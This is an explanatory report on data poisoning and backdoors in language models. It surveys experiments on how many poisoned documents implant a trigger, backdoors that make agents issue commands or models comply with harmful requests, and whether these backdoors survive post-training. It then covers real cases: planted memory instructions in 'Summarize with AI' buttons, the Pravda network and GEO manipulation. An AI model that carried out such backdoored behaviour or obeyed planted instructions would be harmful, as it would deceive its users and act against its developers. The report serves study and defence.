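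A favourite animal is harmless, but a backdoor can pass from teacher to student in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. They then trained students only on the teachers' number lists, which contained neither names nor French. The students answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and for none of the others. The teachers' rate was 95.5%, and individual students ranged from 15% to almost 39%.

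The students in that test learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next number, which contain more information than the finished lists. When the researchers used finished lists, as a company that bought a dataset would, they needed 4.5 million of them instead of 90,000, and the rate peaked at 17%. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at computer chess, and students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Dubiński and colleagues present these results as proof that such transfer is possible, and say they haven't established how much it matters in commercial practice.

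Related methods relax some of these conditions. In *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a teacher model with a hidden preference for, say, the United Kingdom answers ordinary questions briefly, and filters remove answers that hint at the subject. Student models trained on the remaining answers picked up the preference, even across model families, such as from Google's Gemma-3 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Feng and colleagues report that later work found faint traces of the preference in the answers, which people and AI reviewers could often identify. The effect may therefore come more from hints that the filters missed than from hidden signals. Most of the tests used datasets made up entirely of such answers, and the effect depended on their share of the data rather than their number, unlike the effect of the invented word in the spam filter.

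An attacker may not need to write any training examples. Feng and colleagues also tested a method that selects records from an existing collection of human preferences, each showing two answers and which one people preferred. The software keeps the records that best fit a model with the hidden bias, and a student model trained on that selection can acquire the bias. Because every record is genuine and unaltered, a buyer who checked them against the original collection would find no discrepancies and would have to ask how the supplier had chosen them.

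## How many poisoned examples does it take, and does the effect last?

An attacker may need fewer than a hundred poisoned examples or several hundred thousand, depending mainly on which stage of training they can reach and how complicated the planted behaviour is. The arithmetic for the spam filter suggested that a rare trigger takes a fixed number of poisoned examples, however much clean data there is. Researchers have tested whether this holds for language models by deliberately poisoning their training data.

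### Counting poison as a share of the data

Until recently, researchers who studied pretraining usually described an attacker's strength as a share of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Yiming Zhang, Javier Rando and colleagues let the attacker control 0.1% of the data. In a dataset of a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), that is a billion tokens of the attacker's text.

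The team pretrained models of about 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. They then used only clean data to turn the models into chatbots, first fine-tuning them on example answers and then training them to prefer the better of two answers. They tested four attacks separately. Three were backdoors, which made the model write gibberish, repeat its confidential instructions, or comply with dangerous requests when it received the trigger. The fourth had no trigger and made the model favour one product over another, or present a false comparison as true, for every user who asked.

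Three of the four attacks survived post-training. Models with the gibberish backdoor produced nonsense for up to 100% of prompts containing the trigger, and their answers to other prompts were as coherent as those of clean models. The fourth attack, a backdoor for dangerous requests, failed. Its trigger often garbled the answers, but the poisoned models were no more likely than clean ones to give harmful help. The gibberish attack still clearly worked when the researchers lowered the poisoning rate to 0.001%.

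Zhang and colleagues argued that an attacker could poison 0.1% of a model's training data. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the open dataset they used, and an attacker might edit 6.5% of Wikipedia before a copy is taken, which is roughly 0.27% of the dataset. That argument is weaker for the newer dataset that Graf and colleagues examined, where Wikipedia's share is so small that even rewriting every article would not reach 0.1% of the documents.

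If an attacker had to poison a fixed share of the training data, large models would be safer than small ones. Developers train large models on more text, so the attacker would have to write more poisoned examples.

### 250 documents

In October 2025, Alexandra Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published evidence against that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found efficient. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the usual amount of text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random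 positions and trained three models for each combination, 72 in all.

Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a run of random tokens. A model that had learned the backdoor would write gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured this by perplexity, or how unpredictable a text is to a language model. A perplexity of 100 means roughly that the model gave the average token a 1% chance of coming next. The researchers gave each model 300 openings of ordinary documents, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was then noticeably degraded.

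The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, where the increase in perplexity exceeded 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Poisoning the largest model at the 0.1% rate that Zhang and colleagues had assumed would have taken about 155,000 documents of that length.

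Souly and colleagues also tested a subtler backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They took a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued its pretraining with between 0.1% and 5% poisoned data. The attack's success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had processed, whatever their share of the data. The main exception was that the attack needed more examples when the researchers packed many of them close together, which they consider unlikely in a real attack.

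The share still matters to an attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that the damage to a model's performance on clean text approximately follows a power law:

damage ≈ C × (poisoning rate)ᵃ

Here the damage is the relative increase in perplexity, and C and a are fitted to the results and drift as training goes on. Under this rule, adding the same 250 documents to a larger dataset does less damage because the poisoning rate is lower.

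### Poisoning during fine-tuning

An attacker who can reach the fine-tuning data needs even fewer examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, on data that taught it to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples and changed little when they varied the total amount of data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

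The researchers repeated the test on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's public fine-tuning service, this time with the backdoor that switches to German. The attack success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. According to a formula they fitted to these results, an attacker needs only about five more poisoned examples to reach the same success rate in a dataset of 100,000 than in one of 1,000. They caution that other formulas might fit the data as well.

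The company's own training settings also affect how many poisoned examples an attacker needs. In a dataset of 1,000 examples, the attacker needed about 20 poisoned ones at the highest learning rate tested and 90 at the lowest. (The learning rate controls how far each batch of examples moves the model's parameters.) Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a similar number in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*. They fine-tuned open-weight models on 24,500 examples, 4,500 of which taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of those 4,500 examples (2%) was enough for the attack to succeed more than 90% of the time.

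A supplier who guarantees that 99.9% of 100,000 records are sound could still deliver 100 bad ones, which would have been enough for most of these attacks.

### Planting a command in an agent

The backdoors described so far changed what a model wrote. An AI agent also acts on what it writes, for example by running commands on a computer, so a backdoor in one could do more direct harm. In October 2026, Xinyan Hu, Pingbang Hu and colleagues reported in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that poisoned pretraining data could make an agent issue an unwanted command.

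Researchers pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1%, or about 500,000 short documents, was poisoned. They then used clean data to train each model as a command-line agent, first through fine-tuning, then preference training, and finally practice on tasks that software could mark as right or wrong.

The team compared two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters, which the attacker would have to put somewhere the agent would read it, such as a web page. The other was ordinary text already found in the target's environment, such as a folder path containing a company's name. With this second kind, the attacker has nothing more to do after poisoning the data. The team gave each agent about 1,000 prompts containing a trigger and ran every prompt 32 times. The table gives the results after all post-training.

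| Model size (parameters) | Natural trigger, at least one success in 32 attempts | Natural trigger, single attempt | Rare string, at least one success in 32 attempts | Rare string, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues emphasise the 32-attempt figures, arguing that an agent in use will meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for a natural trigger in a busy office, but the single-attempt rates are easier to compare with other studies. The rare-string successes were concentrated in a minority of prompts. If every attempt had an independent 1.8% chance of success, about 44% of prompts would have produced the command at least once in 32 attempts, but only 10.5% did.

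The figures are averages of three training runs, which differed widely. For the 1.7-billion model with the natural trigger, the 32-attempt rate ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. The poison almost certainly caused the behaviour, though, because models pretrained on clean data never issued the command, and after post-training the poisoned ones issued it in at most 0.06% of attempts without the trigger. Ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem, since the poisoned 4-billion models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after pretraining and the clean one scored 58.3%.

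The way the attacker writes the poison also matters. Hu and colleagues tried mock conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command, and ordinary prose that states the connection between trigger and command as if it were a fact. With the natural trigger, prose achieved the 92.7% in the table, compared with 3.2% for mock conversations. The researchers suggest that clean post-training easily replaces a learned response but doesn't correct a false belief. Prose is also harder to filter out because it looks like any other technical document.

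The attack became much weaker when the team used less poison. They tested lower rates on the 4-billion model with the rare string, training one model at each rate. The 32-attempt success rate in this series was 20.0% at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, 0.8% at 0.01%, and 1.4% at 0.0005%. The researchers attribute the slight rise at the lowest rate to chance. The single-attempt success rate at 0.0005% was 0.07%, or about one in 1,400. The model never issued the command on the same tasks without the trigger, so a very faint trace of the backdoor probably survived.

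That lowest rate corresponds to about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. A similar quantity of poison reliably produced gibberish in one study and had almost no effect in the other. This is probably partly because any nonsense counts as gibberish, whereas the agent had to reproduce a particular command. Souly and colleagues also tested for gibberish straight after pretraining, while the agents had been through three more stages of training.

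Hu and colleagues also tried 250 of their own documents, which were much shorter and totalled only about 50,000 tokens. The success rate was 0.0% in all five combinations of model size and trigger they tested. The 250-document figure therefore applies to one simple behaviour, and an attacker with a different aim may need many more.

### Does a larger model make the attack easier?

Hu and colleagues found that attack success rose with model size, whereas Souly and colleagues found it roughly flat. The experiments differed in how much clean data the larger models received. In Hu and colleagues' agent study, every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens with the same amount of poison, so only model size changed. In Souly and colleagues' study, larger models received more clean data.

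These findings are compatible if larger models learn more from each poisoned example but extra clean data dilutes the poison a little. Souly and colleagues offer roughly this explanation. If it is correct, the two effects nearly cancelled out in their experiment, and the agent study shows the effect of model size alone.

The agent study also included some runs in which the clean data grew with the model. With the rare string and 50,000 poisoned documents, the 32-attempt success rate was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. A rule based only on the number of poisoned documents would not predict that pattern, but the results are inconclusive because each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs in the main experiment varied a great deal.

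Other studies also disagree about whether larger models are more vulnerable. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models were more likely to reveal their instructions, but saw no clear effect of size on the other attacks. Graf and colleagues found that the preferences they planted faded more in larger models. After fine-tuning, models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15% of the effect, compared with about 40% at 65 million. Those models were very small, and the attack had no trigger. On present evidence, a company shouldn't assume that a large model is safer, but the evidence that larger models are more vulnerable comes mainly from models with up to 4 billion parameters.

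### Does later training remove a backdoor?

The question of whether backdoors last attracted wide attention in 2024, when Evan Hubinger and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*. They fine-tuned backdoors into a model from Anthropic's Claude family and then gave it standard safety training. According to Souly and colleagues' summary, the backdoors persisted, particularly in larger models and in those that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Zhang and colleagues object that Hubinger's team planted the backdoors by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data. The experiment shows that a well-established backdoor can survive safety training, but not that an outsider could establish one by posting text on the web.

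Souly and colleagues found that training on clean data weakened their backdoors. Further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor that made the model switch to German. How quickly it weakened depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the data, and they couldn't explain why. In the fine-tuning tests, putting all the poisoned examples first, followed by 100,000 clean ones, reduced the attack success rate almost to zero.

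Souly and colleagues also imitated safety training by teaching the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30%, and for Pythia the rate fell almost to zero. This training directly contradicted the planted behaviour, but a developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted can't target it so precisely. Souly and colleagues state that they did not demonstrate an attack that survives realistic post-training, although Hu and colleagues cite the study as evidence that backdoors survive post-training.

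Sanderson and colleagues gave models clean preference training after poisoned fine-tuning. The poisoning planted a backdoor that made the models comply with harmful requests, and the backdoor worked well immediately after fine-tuning. Two common preference training methods, DPO and PPO, each reduced its success almost to zero in models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. DPO learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, while PPO first uses the pairs to train a second model that scores answers.

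The backdoor worked again when the attacker could also poison the preference data. With DPO on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, poisoning up to 4% of the refusal examples in fine-tuning had no effect by itself. Poisoning 1.5% of the preference data alone gave a success rate of 92.8%, and poisoning 0.5% in fine-tuning and 1% in the preference data gave 100%. With PPO, neither attack worked alone, but the two together largely succeeded in the larger models. A company that tests each dataset separately could therefore miss an attack that spans both.

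Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training switches a backdoor off without removing it, but their experiments support a more limited claim. In the two-stage tests, the backdoor was still active when the poisoned preference training began, so the poisoned training may have preserved it rather than revived it. When they placed a clean DPO stage between the poisoned fine-tuning and the poisoned PPO, the backdoor did not return. This suggests that a clean stage can have a lasting benefit, although it doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone.

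The studies may disagree about persistence largely because the later training covered different behaviour. Safety training contains many examples of refusing harmful requests, so it works against a backdoor that makes a model comply with them. That kind of backdoor did not survive in Zhang and colleagues' experiments or in Sanderson and colleagues'. Ordinary post-training contains little that would contradict a rule about a folder path, and the agent backdoor survived all three stages. The studies also used different models and amounts of poison, so this explanation remains a conjecture. A company that fine-tunes a supplier's model on its own clean records may therefore leave a backdoor untouched if those records are unrelated to the planted behaviour. Further training does not replace scanners and repair methods designed to deal with backdoors.

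### Larger models and real filters

The experiments behind the 250-document result covered models of up to 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens of training data. Xander Davies and Yarin Gal, two of the researchers, wrote in their announcement that the result holds "regardless of model size or training data volume". However, the full dataset from which Zhang and colleagues drew their sample is about eight times larger than the 260 billion tokens tested, and Hu and colleagues describe the leading commercial models as orders of magnitude larger than their own. Nobody has published an equivalent test at that scale. The trend across a more than twentyfold range of data makes it plausible that the number stays low, but this is an extrapolation.

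The researchers also put their poison straight into the training data, bypassing the filters that developers apply to web text. Zhang and colleagues expect that some filters would catch gibberish and some would catch harmful conversations, but that most would miss poison written in normal English. They did not test this. Graf and colleagues did put their planted comments through such filters and found a yield of about one page in 750. At that rate, if comments worked as well as whole documents, an attacker would have to try roughly 1.9 million pages to place the 2,500 documents that left a faint trace in the agent study, and about 370 million to place the 500,000 behind its main results.

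The planted behaviours were also simple. Hu and colleagues' agents had to reproduce one fixed command, and the researchers don't know whether poisoned pretraining data could teach an agent to hide a different flaw in each program it edits. Zhang and colleagues suggest that large developers could learn more about real training runs by planting harmless backdoors in their own pretraining data at several poisoning rates and checking which remain in the finished model.

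## Has poisoning happened outside the laboratory?

People have fed false material to working AI systems many times, but few of the documented cases resemble the attacks that researchers have measured. Most changed what a chatbot looked up, or what an assistant had saved about its user, without changing the model's parameters. There is no publicly confirmed case of an outsider altering the parameters of a deployed commercial language model by poisoning its training data.

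### Systems that learn from their users

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot meant to talk like a young American, on Twitter in March 2016, and said it would get smarter as people chatted with it. Within a day, users got it to post racist and misogynistic abuse, and Microsoft took it offline. Peter Lee, a senior research executive at the company, apologised two days after the launch and blamed a coordinated attack by some users on a vulnerability in the system.

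Writers on AI security often give Tay as an early example of data poisoning, but it is unclear how much the model learned from the abuse, because Microsoft did not publicly explain the vulnerability. Many of the worst posts came from a feature that made Tay repeat whatever a user typed, which would not change the model's parameters. Other posts came without such a request, as one would expect if Tay had learned from hostile conversations. Either way, Microsoft published abuse under its own name and lost the product.

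Spam filters provide better evidence, because the companies that run them can see the false reports arrive. Elie Bursztein, who led anti-abuse research at Google, wrote in 2018 that some advanced spam groups had tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam", the same method the sender used in the "prize" example. He counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018, but did not establish how much extra spam reached users.

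The evidence about malware is thinner. MITRE, an American non-profit, includes a case from 2020 in ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, software that criminals use to lock a victim's files. They traced the rise to many near-identical samples that somebody had uploaded within a short time to a service where security firms share suspicious files. The uploader had used a software tool to generate the samples from one original. Some of them did not run, but scanners still assigned them to the family. A malware detector trained on those uploads would have learned partly from junk, though nobody has publicly shown that any product got worse.

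### The ByteDance intern

Employees with access to the training system can interfere with it directly. In October 2024, rumours spread on Chinese social media that an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, had badly damaged a large language model. The company confirmed part of the story. Tech.co's *TikTok Parent ByteDance Fired an Intern for Sabotaging AI Training* quotes its statement that the intern had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project in the commercial technology team. ByteDance had dismissed him in August, and it informed his university and industry associations.

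ByteDance then sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), the company alleged that he had tampered with the project in June and July because he was unhappy with how the company allocated resources, but said he had not affected its official projects or other business. The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024), a Reuters story, names him as Tian Keyu and describes the alleged target more broadly, as the company's infrastructure for training large language models.

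Chen's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project* reports that a Beijing court accepted the case, which means only that it could proceed. The coverage dates from late 2024 and includes no verdict, so the account of what Tian did still comes from ByteDance. While the suit was pending, a paper with Tian as first author won an award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, according to Yicai Global's *Ex-Intern Sued by ByteDance Wins Global AI Paper Award*. ByteDance's commercial products and technology department had published the paper with Peking University.

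The lawsuit alleges sabotage of code, not of training examples. NIST's glossary classes changes to the training process as model poisoning, so this would qualify if the defendant meant to change how the model behaved. If he only meant to make the training fail, it would be ordinary sabotage. Either way, checking the training data would not have revealed it.

### The Pravda network

In February 2024 VIGINUM, a French government agency, exposed a group of websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda across Europe in several languages. Researchers now call it the Pravda network. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper about a multilingual language model, reports that it had more than 190 sites and 3.6 million articles in 2024.

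The sites don't seem to be meant mainly for human readers. American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* recalls that they were so hard for visitors to use that their main purpose seemed to be automated collection. The group introduced the term "LLM grooming" for publishing false stories in bulk to influence what language models write. Katharina Bews, a data journalist at the German broadcaster NDR, reached a similar conclusion about the German edition, which has published more than 800,000 articles in three years. Volny.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports her finding that 80% of the German edition's sources were Telegram channels.

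NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested whether the effort was working. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. The chatbots identified the claims as disinformation in 48.2% of cases and gave inconclusive answers in 18.2%, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*.

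A peer-reviewed study, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower rate weeks later. On 22 April 2025, its researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok, using four separate instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. The chatbots cited a Pravda site in 34 answers (8%), almost all from Copilot, but only four of those answers used the site to support a false claim.

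The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. The researchers took five questions from NewsGuard, based three on claims that reputable media had widely debunked, and based five on obscure stories that only Pravda sites carried. The NewsGuard questions produced 14 of the 34 citations and the obscure ones the other 20. The researchers conclude that chatbots cite the network mainly when they find little else on a subject, which is known as a data void. They also criticise NewsGuard for withholding its full set of questions, using questions designed to evade safety filters, and mixing answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it. The last criticism is hard to assess because the breakdown in The Decoder lists debunked claims separately.

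A data void and a deliberate campaign can also work together. A publisher who wants chatbots to repeat a claim will do best on subjects that nobody else covers, so a modestly successful campaign would also be cited mostly on obscure questions. The study can't fully separate the two explanations, and its researchers acknowledge that somebody may create a data void on purpose. It shows more convincingly that people who ask about widely reported subjects will seldom see this material.

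*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study from a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, also suggests that the Pravda network itself has a small direct role. The study analysed 18,263 answers from four AI assistants about Latvia's parliamentary election. Pravda sites accounted for 1% of the citations of hostile-state sources, and most of the others were to Russian state media and institutions that publish openly. The assistants cited hostile-state sources in 34.6% of answers to questions in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian.

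Exposure did not rise before the election, so the researchers attribute the pattern mainly to how the assistants search, and less to coordinated interference. They found the citations most often on well-documented topics, so a lack of other sources can't explain them. In NDR's much smaller test, chatbots named Pravda as a source in 2 of 30 queries.

Researchers still find high rates of repeated false or contested claims when they choose narrow questions. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports tests on claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream outlets barely covered. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated a contested or false claim in about 70% of 128 answers. Mistral presented the claim as true in 48% of the answers that repeated one, and Claude in 28%. Mistral's answers also varied when the researchers asked it eight times whether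 Russia had taken a particular Ukrainian village. Some said there was no evidence, and others stated the capture as fact.

The British think tank Demos studied claims from a Russian propaganda organisation under EU sanctions. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that about one in six of 3,000 answers from five models supported or amplified the claims, while 52% rebutted them. Both studies looked for weak spots, so neither figure estimates how often chatbots mislead people in ordinary use.

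All this evidence concerns answers that chatbots give using web search. Sadeghi and Blachez described the network as targeting the data that chatbots retrieve. None of these studies tested whether Pravda articles had changed a model's parameters, which would require asking the same questions with search switched off and, ideally, comparing the model with one trained without the network's pages.

However, the articles may well have reached some training sets. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors regularly cited Pravda sites, and developers commonly train on Wikipedia. The developers of TildeOpen removed Russian state propaganda, including the Pravda network, from their training data and believed that nobody had done such filtering before. If they were right, other developers have probably trained on some of these pages, but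 nobody has measured the effects.

It is easier to establish that people intend to influence AI systems than that they have caused harm. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials that "we can actually change worldwide AI". Lautman's *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies* summarises Bloomberg's reporting on leaked plans from the Social Design Agency, a Russian organisation under Western sanctions. The plans include imitations of Wikipedia for AI developers to collect, and more than 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany.

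The American Sunlight Project estimates that chatbot users in the EU receive at least 500,000 "Russian-influenced" answers about Ukraine each month. The group multiplied survey figures on chatbot use by the popularity of Ukraine as a search topic and the average number of prompts per visit. It then multiplied the result by about 18%, the share of answers that cited Russian state-attributed sources in a study by ISD, a research organisation. Some of ISD's questions favoured Russia, and those were more likely to produce such citations. A chatbot can also cite a state source while contradicting it, so the estimate does not measure how many people the answers misled.

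### Companies that want better recommendations

In February 2026, Microsoft reported 50 hidden prompts from ordinary businesses in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. One of the businesses sold security products. Clicking a "Summarize with AI" button opened an assistant with a prompt already filled in, which contained a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. The most aggressive prompts put whole passages of marketing copy into the assistant's memory.

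The companies could add the buttons with free tools such as CiteMET. In *Microsoft found an LLM attack in the wild* (de Wet, 2026), the tool's maker said the word "remember" was never meant to be coercive. But it is hard to see an instruction to favour a company in all future conversations as anything else, particularly when the button hides it from the user.

Microsoft counted attempts but did not publish how many assistants' memories had changed. It reports that success varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Its examples of harm are hypothetical, including a finance chief who commits millions to a cloud supplier because of an instruction planted weeks before. Microsoft sells tools for detecting such links, but the wording of the prompts it published supports its account of what the companies were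 trying to do.

In China, companies can pay specialists to influence chatbots' answers, a service called generative engine optimisation (GEO) by analogy with search engine optimisation. Honest GEO makes accurate material easier for AI systems to find. On 15 March 2026, the state broadcaster's annual consumer-rights programme exposed a dishonest version. *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026) reports that reporters invented a smart wristband called Apollo-9, with features such as "quantum-entanglement sensors", and used a GEO platform to promote it with more than a dozen articles. Within hours, two mainstream AI models were recommending it. *AI Poisoning* (China Media Project, 2026) adds that the software was openly for sale on a Chinese shopping site.

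The broadcaster staged that test, but The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026) reports that some real users still received the false recommendation a day after the broadcast, although most chatbots later described the wristband as fictitious. The same article relays a Chinese report that a boiler manufacturer in Qingdao bought a six-month GEO package, during which AI assistants put the company at the top of their answers about recommended boiler brands. The GEO firm had used AI to write articles and posted them from thousands of accounts.

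Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) describes a similar trade in financial information. A GEO executive said that listed companies meet their publicists and GEO vendors before earnings releases to plan what chatbots will tell investors. The service costs roughly 50,000 yuan (about $7,000) a quarter, and vendors guarantee that 80% to 90% of investors who ask a chatbot about the earnings will see the company's preferred version. Those figures come from people who sell the service, so boards should treat them as unverified.

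Some accounts of the Chinese cases confuse search with training. OECD's *AI Data Poisoning via GEO Manipulates Recommendations and Misleads Consumers in China* (2026), an incident database entry with an AI-generated description, says that marketing firms poisoned training data. But the wristband almost certainly reached the chatbots through search, because a search tool can find a new page almost at once, whereas developers don't retrain large models within hours. Lian Yunbo, an expert at a Chinese government research institute, draws the same distinction in Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), comparing the method to giving the AI a reading room stocked with doctored material.

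ByteDance said that its chatbot Doubao was unaffected, and Alibaba said that such techniques had not affected the core reasoning ability of its Qwen model. Alibaba's statement could be true even if Qwen had recommended the wristband, because a model with sound reasoning can still repeat false information from a page.

The trade continued after the exposure. In June, Beijing Youth Daily found that vendors had renamed their services, using terms such as "source management", and that the publicity had made more people aware of the business. In September, China's advertising industry issued a standard that separates legitimate optimisation from manipulation, according to Search Engine Journal's *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal*.

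### Poisoning as protest

Some people poison data openly, to discourage AI companies from taking creative work without permission. Nightshade, a tool that researchers at the University of Chicago released in January 2024, alters pictures so that a model trained on them might learn to draw a cat when someone asks for a dog. In the researchers' own experiments, fewer than 100 altered images could corrupt how Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used image generator, drew one subject.

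Poison Fountain, a project that anonymous activists announced in January 2026, encourages website owners to feed corrupted text, including faulty computer code, to the programs that collect training data. No published measurement shows that either project has damaged a model in commercial use. TechRadar points out that AI companies filter and clean their data, which makes commercial models much harder to poison than activists may expect. Because these campaigns are public, developers can also learn what to look for and exclude participating sites. Smaller developers with weaker filters may be more exposed, though they are not the activists' intended targets.

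### How strong is the evidence?

The evidence is strongest for attempts at poisoning. Microsoft found the prompts, anyone can visit the Pravda sites, and Google could see false reports reaching its filter. There is also good evidence that planted pages can change the answers of a chatbot that searches the web. The harm is much less certain. Apart from Tay's abusive posts, these cases include no measured loss to a company or its customers, and it would be hard to trace a bad purchase or investment back to one planted page.

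News reports sometimes fill that gap with the 250-document experiment, as Caixin Global and Volny.cz do in their accounts of GEO and the Pravda network. But that experiment concerned pretraining, so it does not show how many web pages it takes to influence a chatbot's search.

Several cases come close to being an outside attack on a commercial language model's parameters, but none fully fits that description. Outsiders attacked Gmail's filter, which was in commercial use but was not a language model, and the damage is unknown. The ByteDance case involved an insider and a research project. PoisonGPT and Katie Paxton-Fear's altered model were demonstrations.

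The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that nobody has poisoned a model outside the laboratory. Ordinary tests miss backdoors, and current detection methods may miss them too. Developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can't search it for poison, and a company that finds some may prefer not to announce it. Suppose attackers had poisoned ten commercial models, and each attack independently had a 5% chance of becoming public. The chance that we would have heard of none is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If each attack had a 50% chance of becoming public, the chance that we would have heard of none would be about 0.1%.

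The chance that a poisoning attack would be discovered is unknown and depends on the attack. If poisoning had made a popular chatbot noticeably worse for everyone, it would probably have come to light, because millions of people would have seen the effect. The public record is therefore more reassuring about crude attacks like this than about backdoors.

The table sets out what the evidence establishes in each case.

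| Case | What was altered | Who established it, and how | Harm that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | The chatbot's posts; whether its parameters changed is unclear | Microsoft, from its own system; the posts were public | Abusive posts and a withdrawn product |
| Gmail's filter, 2017–18 | Users' spam reports, which serve as training labels | Google, from the reports it received | Extra spam not established |
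| Ransomware samples, 2020 | Files on a shared malware service | McAfee, by comparing the samples | None shown |
| ByteDance, 2024 | Code in a training project, allegedly | ByteDance, in a statement and a lawsuit; no verdict reported | One research project disrupted, according to the company |
| Pravda network, 2024–26 | Web pages that chatbots retrieve; possibly training data | VIGINUM exposed the sites; Sadeghi and Blachez, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* and Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues tested chatbots | False claims in some answers; effect on readers unmeasured |
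| "Summarize with AI" buttons, 2026 | Assistants' memory, where the prompts worked | Microsoft, from links in emails | Only hypothetical examples |
| Chinese GEO services, 2026 | Web pages that chatbots retrieve | The state broadcaster, by a staged test; later press reports | Some users saw a fictitious product recommended; losses unmeasured |
| Nightshade and Poison Fountain, 2024–26 | Images and text intended for training sets | The projects' own makers | None shown in commercial models |

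## How does unintended bias arise, and what has it done?

Unintended bias is better documented than data poisoning, and some of the evidence comes from systems that hospitals and police forces were already using. The bias comes mostly from the training data, which may record unfair decisions, measure the wrong thing, leave out some groups, or reflect the system's own earlier choices.

The best-known cases became public in 2018 and 2019. They are a better guide to how bias arises than to how today's products behave.

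### Past decisions as the target

A company that wants software to pick good applicants needs examples of them, and the easiest record to use is often its own past hiring decisions. The model's target (what it learns to predict) is then managers' decisions rather than applicants' ability.

If a hiring model is trained on the decisions of managers who undervalued women, it will tend to give women lower scores. Deleting the gender column doesn't solve the problem, because the model can still use other clues in a résumé, such as the name of a college or a sports team.

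Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool is the usual example. The Reuters story *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) is based on five people familiar with the project. It reports that a team began building software in 2014 to rate applicants from one to five stars. The team created 500 models for different jobs and locations, and taught each one to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. Those résumés were submitted over ten years, and most came from men.

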